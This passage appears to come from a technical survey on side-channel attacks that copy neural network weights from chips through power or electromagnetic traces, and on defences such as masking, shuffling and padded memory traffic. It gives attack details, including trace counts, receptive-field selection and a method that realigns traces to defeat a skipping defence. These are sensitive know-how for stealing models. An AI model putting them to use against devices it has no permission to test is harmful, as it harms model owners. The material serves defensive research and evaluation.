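The position of batch normalization determines how often this happens. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, it comes after the ReLU and produces both positive and negative values, so only the final layer has the problem. A reversed sign in that layer makes the copy consistently misjudge one class, which the attacker can notice and correct with a few labelled pictures. If batch normalization comes before the ReLU, every later layer receives only zero or positive inputs. In that case, Qaiss and colleagues checked each filter's sign in the next layer, where the wrong choice gave much lower correlations.

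### A good copy needs fewer traces than an exact one

An attacker who accepts small errors in the weights needs far fewer traces. With the Hamming distance model, 5,000 traces gave a copy of the classifier about as accurate as the original, while the Hamming weight model needed 20,000. Adversarial examples made on these copies fooled the original about as often as examples made on an exact replica.

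Rounding helps because it also removes small errors. In one test, researchers changed a single weight by the smallest possible amount, and within a few additions the running sum was identical to the correct one more than 80% of the time. ReLU also removes errors when the true and wrong values are both negative. Convolution and max pooling made errors more common because each output depends on several inputs, any of which may be wrong.

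The survey by Horváth and colleagues reported, based on simulations that added random noise to the weights, that errors spreading between layers make weight extraction inefficient. The later results suggest that small errors are less of a problem than the survey reported, at least in 16-bit arithmetic. The main obstacle in deep layers is getting enough variety in the data.

The same approach became much more expensive for two larger networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18:

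| Network | Layers to recover | Weights | Accuracy of original | Noise-free traces to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 8 | about 550,000 | 84.45% | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million | 92.78% | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million | 92.59% | more than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have a similar number of weights, so depth seems to matter more than size. The ResNet-18 attack failed in the second-to-last layer, after about 2,400 hours of GPU time that would cost more than $5,000 to rent.

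In VGG-11, the second layer needed 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces grows exponentially with depth, but the growth must slow down later in the network. If the number had kept doubling, the eleventh layer would have needed about 256,000 traces, and 20,000 were enough for the whole network. Results from three networks clearly show that deeper layers need more traces, but three networks are too few to establish a growth rate.

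### Choosing where to look

Most CPA studies record each filter at one fixed position. That works badly in a trained network, because some positions may receive zeros for nearly every picture. With a convolution, the attacker can choose a better position.

Qaiss and colleagues therefore choose a receptive field separately for each weight. They use the layers recovered so far to calculate the inputs at every position, then pick the position where the input to that weight takes the most distinct values. If a weight's input were almost always zero in the corner of the image but took 3,000 different values near the centre, the attacker would use the centre. Choosing positions this way needs no new measurements if the recordings already cover the whole layer.

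With 40,000 noise-free traces, the attack on VGG-11 failed when it used a fixed receptive field, but choosing the best receptive field for each weight produced a copy as accurate as the original. This method also improved the results for ResNet-18, though not enough to recover the whole network. Kraken also uses weight sharing, but it adds up the leakage from several positions instead of choosing the best one.

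A weight in a fully connected layer multiplies only one input. If that input is zero in every recorded run, the weight never changes the running sum and CPA cannot recover it. This happened to many weights in the second-to-last layer of VGG-11. The recovered copy was still as accurate as the original, because the inputs to those weights were zero.

Other layer types fall between these two cases. The attacker can also choose among positions for a depthwise or pointwise filter, though no position helps if a depthwise filter's only input channel is always zero. Pruned weights should be easy to recover if the chip still multiplies by them, because the running sum then stays the same even for a nonzero input.

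### What noise does to the attack

Qaiss and colleagues then added random noise to the simulated traces of the CIFAR-10 classifier. They measured the noise on the same scale as the Hamming distance, so a standard deviation of 4 means that readings are typically off by about four bits. At that level, making a working copy took about 200,000 traces. At a standard deviation of 8, it took about 400,000, and at 16, even 800,000 were not enough.

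The noise in a real GPU measurement was estimated by simulating the BarraCUDA attack and adjusting the simulated noise until the results matched those of the original experiment. This gave a standard deviation of 850. With that noise and 12.24 million traces, the simulated attack recovered 85.76% of the first layer's weights exactly and 76.39% of the second layer's. As in the original experiment, the network had random weights and the attacker was given the correct earlier values.

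They then tested a trained EfficientNet on realistic images, chose the best receptive fields and let the attacker's errors carry forward. With the same number of traces, the attack recovered only 33.9% of the first layer's 864 weights exactly, and 1.74% of the second layer's.

A rough calculation shows why even 12.24 million traces may not identify a weight exactly. The Hamming weight of 16 random bits has a standard deviation of 2, so at this noise level the correct guess has a correlation of about 2/850, or 0.0024. With this many traces, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.0003, so the correct guess should stand out clearly from an unrelated one. But a neighbouring guess that gives nearly the same predictions has nearly the same correlation, and noise can easily rank it above the correct one.

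Some of the wrong weights may therefore be close to the true ones, and the percentage of exact matches understates how well the first layer was recovered. The noise estimate is also indirect and applies to one measurement setup. Kraken's much lower trace counts suggest that better leakage models can make a large difference, though Kraken used 8-bit weights and chosen inputs. Even so, Qaiss and colleagues found that recovery of the full network fails at noise levels well below 850. They doubt that cleaner recordings and more traces will be enough.

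Integer networks may be easier targets because integer sums are exact, so rounding causes no collisions. In two's complement, a change of sign also flips many bits, which should reduce the sign problem. The data would still become less varied in deeper layers. Qaiss and colleagues leave integer networks to future work.

### CPA and the state oracle

Without noise, CPA recovers far more weights per trace than the state oracle does per query. Even with a perfect oracle, copying the shortened MobileNet took nearly 100 queries per hidden weight. The noise-free CPA attack approximated about 550,000 weights from 5,000 traces, or about 110 weights per trace. Each trace contains a reading for every step of every sum, so the attacker can use the same traces for all the weights. With the oracle, the attacker has to choose each new input after seeing the previous answer.

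The oracle can give very accurate ratios between weights but not their scale. CPA can also find the scale because it tests the actual numbers the chip stores. However, it is weak at separating adjacent candidates, which rounding may make indistinguishable.

Noise should affect the oracle less, because a masked ReLU on a 32-bit chip separates the two states by 32 bits, whereas two good guesses at a weight may differ by one bit or none. The oracle's 13-trace vote can't be fairly compared with BarraCUDA's millions of traces, because a GPU is a much noisier target than a microcontroller. On microcontrollers, CPA and template attacks have recovered individual weights with a few hundred to a few thousand traces. CPA has also recovered some weights on GPUs, but a trace-based oracle for parallel chips remains an open problem.

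CPA also has less trouble with neurons that are always on, since their running sums leak whether or not the ReLU switches. It can use ordinary images as inputs, while the oracle's search needs very fine adjustments to its inputs.

The two methods could complement each other. The oracle does not cover the output layer, but in the noise-free CPA simulation this was one of the easiest layers to recover exactly, apart from its signs. To combine them, an attacker would first have to find the missing scale of each hidden filter, because CPA needs the real inputs to predict their bits. This requires guessing one number per filter instead of every weight, which looks feasible but would need testing on real traces.

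### Partial copies and larger models

An attacker who cannot recover the whole network may still benefit from recovering its first layers. They can tell where the recovery starts to fail because the best guess no longer has a clearly higher correlation than the other guesses. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers before that point, reset the rest to random values and trained the network on labelled images.

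For all three networks, recovering more layers substantially reduced the number of images needed to train a copy to within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. It also made adversarial examples more likely to work on the original. The experiments used up to 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, which may be better data than a real attacker would have. They also started from layers recovered without noise, so they show how useful a good partial copy is but not how easy it is to get one.

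Many developers adapt a public language model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. An attacker who already has the public model would need to recover only the additional weights. Horvath and colleagues give this as a reason to study leakage from language models even though recovering billions of weights is out of reach.

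Kraken tested Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on a desktop graphics card, and recorded two million traces with an antenna a metre away behind glass. The test assumed that the attacker already knew seven weights in a group and had to find the eighth among 5,106 candidates. In three tests on different weight matrices, the true value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. Information about the weights reaches the antenna, but the paper says that exploiting it is not yet practical.

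Qaiss and colleagues doubt that their methods will scale to large transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They failed to recover a 21-layer network even from perfect measurements, and GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 transformer layers. They did not test any transformers, so they are extrapolating from image classifiers. Kraken isolated one weight at a time by setting individual inputs to zero. An attacker cannot do this with a language model, because the model first converts each piece of text into a fixed list of numbers.

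## Defences and what they leave exposed

A manufacturer can easily make a device return only the predicted class and write its code to take the same time for every input. Hiding the other outputs isn't enough, because the state oracle doesn't use the network's outputs and researchers have copied some networks from labels alone. Constant timing also leaves a leak, since the constant-time ReLU in the clustering experiment still revealed neuron states through its emissions. Stronger defences are designed to stop the attacker from reading a neuron's state, testing guesses at a weight or counting the data that the chip sends to memory.

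### Splitting values into random shares

Masking, a standard defence in cryptography, keeps the chip from handling a secret number directly. (It is unrelated to the mask of 0s or 1s in the constant-time ReLU.) For each run, the chip generates a random number, subtracts it from the secret, and computes with the random number and the difference, which are called shares. In 8-bit arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after 255, it might split 5 into 90 and 171, because 90 + 171 = 261, which wraps around to 5. In the next run it might use 200 and 61. Each share alone is completely random, so the power the chip uses to process it carries no information about the 5.

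Weighted sums are fairly easy to mask. To double a secret number, the chip doubles each share, and the doubled shares add up to the right answer. But the weights are secret too, so the chip has to split both factors of every product. This turns one multiplication into four, because (a₁ + a₂)(w₁ + w₂) has four terms.

ReLU is harder because it depends on the sign, which neither share contains.

| Number | First share | Second share | Leading bits of the shares |
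|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 171 | 0 and 1 |
| −3 (stored as 253) | 90 | 163 | 0 and 1 |

The leading bit of a number in two's complement gives its sign, but here the shares of a positive and a negative number have the same leading bits. Adding the shares would reveal the sign but also expose the number. *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues, 2022) describes converting them to shares that combine bit by bit through exclusive-or (1 if two bits differ, 0 if they match). With 90 again as the first share, the second share is 95 for 5 and 167 for −3. The leading bits are now 0 and 0 for 5, and 0 and 1 for −3. The chip keeps the sign in two shares as well, so it never handles the neuron's state directly.

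Athanasiou and colleagues count 174 basic operations for a masked ReLU, compared with two for an unmasked one. Masked max pooling takes 298 operations per comparison instead of four, and a 2 × 2 window needs three comparisons. Generating the random numbers for masking is also slow. The researchers proved that neurons in the same layer can safely share these numbers, which made their masked fully connected networks nearly six times faster.

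In a t-test on a million traces from a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, the statistic stayed below 4.5, the usual threshold for leakage. But a second test, on the spread of the readings instead of their average, found leakage. Splitting a secret into two shares hides it from an attacker who studies one moment of the trace at a time, but not from one who combines the moments at which the chip handles each share.

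For a rough estimate of the effect on the state oracle, suppose an attacker could read each of the two leading bits correctly 85.9% of the time, the success rate in the clustering experiment. The attacker would get the state right if both readings were right or both wrong, which happens 0.859² + 0.141² = 75.8% of the time. A majority vote over 17 traces would raise this to 99%, which would take seven traces without masking. Single bits are probably much harder to read than the 32-bit mask in that experiment, but two shares give strong protection only if the readings are noisy.

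Dedicated hardware can do much of the extra work in parallel, so masking there can increase chip area instead of running time. An early design, *MaskedNet* (2019), uses shares that add up to the original value, as in the first example. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) notes that such additions leak through the sign bit, and replaces them with adders made of masked logic gates. *BoMaNet* (2020) also masks every operation at the level of individual gates.

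Even masked gates can leak if signals arrive at slightly different times and a gate briefly reacts to both shares of a masked value. *Hardware-Software Co-design for Side-Channel Protected Neural Network Inference* describes a processor that uses gates designed to withstand these glitches. Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues validated it with a million traces. Developers can turn masking off for layers whose weights are already public. The paper discusses integer convolution, ReLU and max pooling only as extensions.

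### Hiding which neuron is active

Coqueret and colleagues suggest masking, a table-based ReLU and a random neuron order as defences against their attack, but they have not tested any of them.

A table-based ReLU looks up its output instead of computing it. The table needs 256 entries for 8-bit numbers but would need more than four billion for 32-bit numbers, so the method suits only low-precision networks. The lookup removes the mask of 0s or 1s that made the state easy to see. However, the processor still uses the pre-activation to find the entry, and in two's complement 1 and −1 differ in seven of their eight bits, so an attacker might still tell the two states apart.

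Computing a layer's neurons in random order leaves their states readable but hides which neuron each state belongs to. Bisection has to compare the same neuron at two inputs, and the attacker identifies that neuron by when its ReLU runs. If a layer computes its 256 neurons in a new order each time, the reading at any given moment comes from the target neuron in only one run out of 256 on average, so the attacker has almost no basis for deciding which half of the interval to keep.

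The attacker could still count the active neurons, because the order doesn't affect the total. If readings are right 85.9% of the time, the attacker would need roughly 1,300 traces to distinguish, with 99% reliability, between two totals that differ by one. A change in the total would reveal only that some neuron had switched, so the attacker would still have to sort critical points by neuron, as in a query-only attack.

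The device must also keep the shuffled order secret, but generating that order can leak it. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) adapts the Fisher–Yates algorithm, a standard way to shuffle a list, to resist side-channel attacks.

### Moving and skipping multiplications

Shuffling also hinders correlation power analysis, because the attacker needs to know when each multiplication happens. If an operation happens at the expected moment with probability p, the attacker needs about 1/p² times as many traces. Shuffling 16 multiplications makes p equal to 1/16, so the attacker would need about 256 times as many. Adding up the readings from all 16 moments reduces this factor to about 16, because the sum always includes the right reading, though it also includes the noise of the other 15.

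*MACPruning* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2025) skips operations instead of shuffling them. On each run, the device ignores randomly chosen input pixels and leaves out the multiplications that use them. Each omission makes the multiplications after it happen earlier than usual, and the attacker doesn't know which products are in the running sum. If the device skips half the pixels, the attacker needs 4 times as many traces for the first weight, 16 times as many for the second and 1,024 times as many for the fifth. An attack that normally takes 1,000 traces would need more than a million by the fifth weight, and the first layer of MobileNetV2 has 864 weights.

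Only the first layer has this protection, because an attacker who can't recover that layer's weights can't compute the inputs to the second. To limit the loss of accuracy, the device never skips the pixels that matter most to the prediction. Measurements on a microcontroller closely matched the predicted increase in the number of traces.

*Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) shows that this defence can still be broken. The processor follows different paths through the code for important pixels, other pixels that it uses, and pixels that it skips, and each path leaves a recognizable pattern in the trace. An attacker can use these patterns to find the multiplications for important pixels, which always happen in the same order, and realign them. Ordinary correlation power analysis then works on the realigned traces.

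Casalino and colleagues built their own version of the defence because the original code had not been released. They targeted 25 important weights in the first layer of a small fully connected network. Ordinary analysis of 50,000 traces recovered three of them, and realigning the traces first raised that to 24. The analysis also recovered all ten of the less important weights they targeted, because the chip leaked information about each of these weights again during the next multiplication. They assumed that the attacker already knew the earlier weights in each neuron.

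The researchers argue that code without branches would not solve the problem, because skipping an operation still looks different from performing it. The important pixels are the ones the device never skips. If it skips each of the others half the time, the chance that a given one is never skipped in 20 runs is about one in a million. The same argument applies to convolutional networks, although the researchers did not test one.

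### Changing the weights or the order of calculation

Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator, does not support the custom instructions that masking needs. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) protect networks on it by training several versions of each layer, which differ as much as possible but work with any version of the other layers. The device picks one version of each layer at random for every run. For a convolution, it has to compute all the versions in random order and discard all but one result.

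In a small fully connected network with two versions of each layer, the highest t-score in the second layer fell from 312 to 101. T-scores grow with the square root of the number of traces, so an attacker could cancel this improvement by recording about ten times as many. The first layer's highest score fell only from 155 to 152, which Kurian and colleagues attribute to leakage of the inputs rather than the weights. In EfficientNet, they used three versions of the first two convolutional layers, and the highest scores in those layers fell by 71% and 49%.

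The paper's strongest setting used eight very different versions and brought the t-scores for most of the small network's second layer below 4.5. That test used 20,000 traces instead of 100,000, which by itself would cut a t-score by more than half. The paper also doesn't report an attempt to recover weights from the protected networks. Since every version works, an attacker would need to recover only one version of each layer.

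*Defending Side-Channel Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel-Level Parallelization* (Zhu, Lin and Zhou) changes the order of calculation instead. Its circuit multiplies one input by the weights of several channels at once, whereas the Tensor Cores that Kraken targeted multiply one weight by many inputs. An attacker who guesses one weight can then predict only one of the products. Guessing 8-bit weights for six channels together would require trying about 280 trillion combinations.

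This defence cut the attack's average success rate from 97.13% to 5.46% in tests on the first convolutional layer of LeNet-5, VGG-16 and MobileNet. The tests used a reprogrammable chip set up as if shared by several cloud customers. About 24% of attacks still succeeded on LeNet-5, compared with fewer than 4.5% on the other two networks. If the three networks counted equally, LeNet-5 alone would bring the average to about 8%, so the published average must give more weight to the larger networks, which the team tested in several configurations.

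LeNet-5 has only six channels in this layer, while the circuit processed 8 to 32 at a time for the other networks. Small networks may therefore get much less protection. The paper doesn't report an attack adapted to the new design, such as one that guesses the weights of two channels together.

### Hiding sizes, addresses and counts

Encryption alone leaves addresses and traffic volumes visible, because the memory needs a readable address to find the data, and encrypted data normally takes up about as much space as the original. An attacker can therefore still use the layer-size equations. Encrypting the weights also doesn't change how many outputs are zero, so if a chip stores only the nonzero outputs, an attacker can still count them.

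Access obfuscation adds misleading traffic. Shrivastava and Sarangi compare two such systems with their own, SparseLock. NeurObfuscator widens, splits or merges layers so that the traffic fits a different architecture. This works poorly on chips that skip zeros, because padding with zeros doesn't change the number of non-zero outputs. DNNCloak makes dummy memory accesses and keeps intermediate results on the chip, which hides when one layer reads another's output. It doesn't stop attacks on zero-skipping chips either.

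SparseLock compresses and encrypts each block of data, then packs the blocks into bins of equal size, 60 kilobytes in the tests. The chip always reads or writes a whole bin and fills unused space with dummy data. One more non-zero output therefore makes no visible difference unless it pushes the data into another bin. HuffDuff, the attack that uses the border effect, normally narrows VGG-16 to between 40 and 70 possible architectures. Shrivastava and Sarangi estimate that about 10⁹⁸ remain possible with SparseLock, and their own attempt to run the attack failed.

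Large differences between layers should still be visible, since ten times as much compressed data needs about ten times as many bins. On simulated accelerators that do not skip zeros, the reported correlation for memory traffic was 0.57 with SparseLock, clearly better than 0.92 for DNNCloak and 0.96 for NeurObfuscator but still far from zero. SparseLock does not protect against power or emission leakage, so an attacker with a probe could still try to read neuron states.

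### Costs and gaps in testing

| Defence | Where researchers measured leakage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Software masking, Athanasiou and colleagues | tiny fully connected network | 5.4 to 5.6 times the running time for fully connected networks, 2.3 to 3.3 times for convolutional ones |
| Hardware masking, *BoMaNet* | fully connected network with two-valued weights | 1.04 times the running time, 5.3 times the logic, 6.7 times the storage cells |
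| Random skipping, Ding and colleagues | first layer | 0.3% to 2.2% more time, 1.7% to 5.7% lower accuracy |
| Several weight versions, Kurian and colleagues | fully connected and convolutional layers | 2.6 to 5.6 times the running time |
| Channel-level parallelism, Zhu and colleagues | first convolution of three networks | 84% less hardware or 83% better timing than a reference design |
| Equal-sized bins, Shrivastava and Sarangi | convolutional networks, in simulation | about a third less speed than with compression alone, plus 0.05 mm² of chip area |

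Zhu and colleagues compare their circuit with both the original and a masked version, but don't make clear which comparison the savings come from. SparseLock runs 1.7 times as fast as the unprotected baseline because compression reduces memory traffic, but compression without the protection would run 2.5 times as fast. Ding and colleagues cite earlier work in which shuffling increased running time by 18%. Nobody has measured the overhead of a table-based ReLU in this setting.

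Max pooling is the least tested part. Athanasiou and colleagues proved their masked version secure under a standard model and measured its running time, but left it out of their leakage test. Max pooling needs protection because its comparisons between neurons could leak ties, which an attacker can use to solve for the filter's weights.

### What an evaluator should test

An evaluator should test the software and chip that customers will receive, because compiler settings can change how a ReLU runs. The gaps and failures above suggest several checks:

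- Test every type of layer and report the number of traces. If a real leak gives a t-score of 4.5 after 20,000 traces, the score should reach about 32 after a million, so a pass applies only up to the number of traces recorded.
- Switch off the random numbers and confirm that the test then detects leakage, as Athanasiou and colleagues did. Their random numbers came from a separate computer, but a product has to generate its own, so the generator needs testing too.
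- Combine readings from different moments to see whether the shares together reveal the secret.
- Choose inputs just on either side of a neuron's critical point and try to tell the two states apart. A t-test on random inputs does not show how well an attacker could do this, with or without repeated measurements.
- Send blank images and images with a single bright pixel, and check whether the amount or timing of memory traffic changes.
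- Attack the device with full knowledge of the defence. The predictions for MACPruning matched the measurements, but they assumed an attacker who ignored the visible difference between skipped and executed operations.
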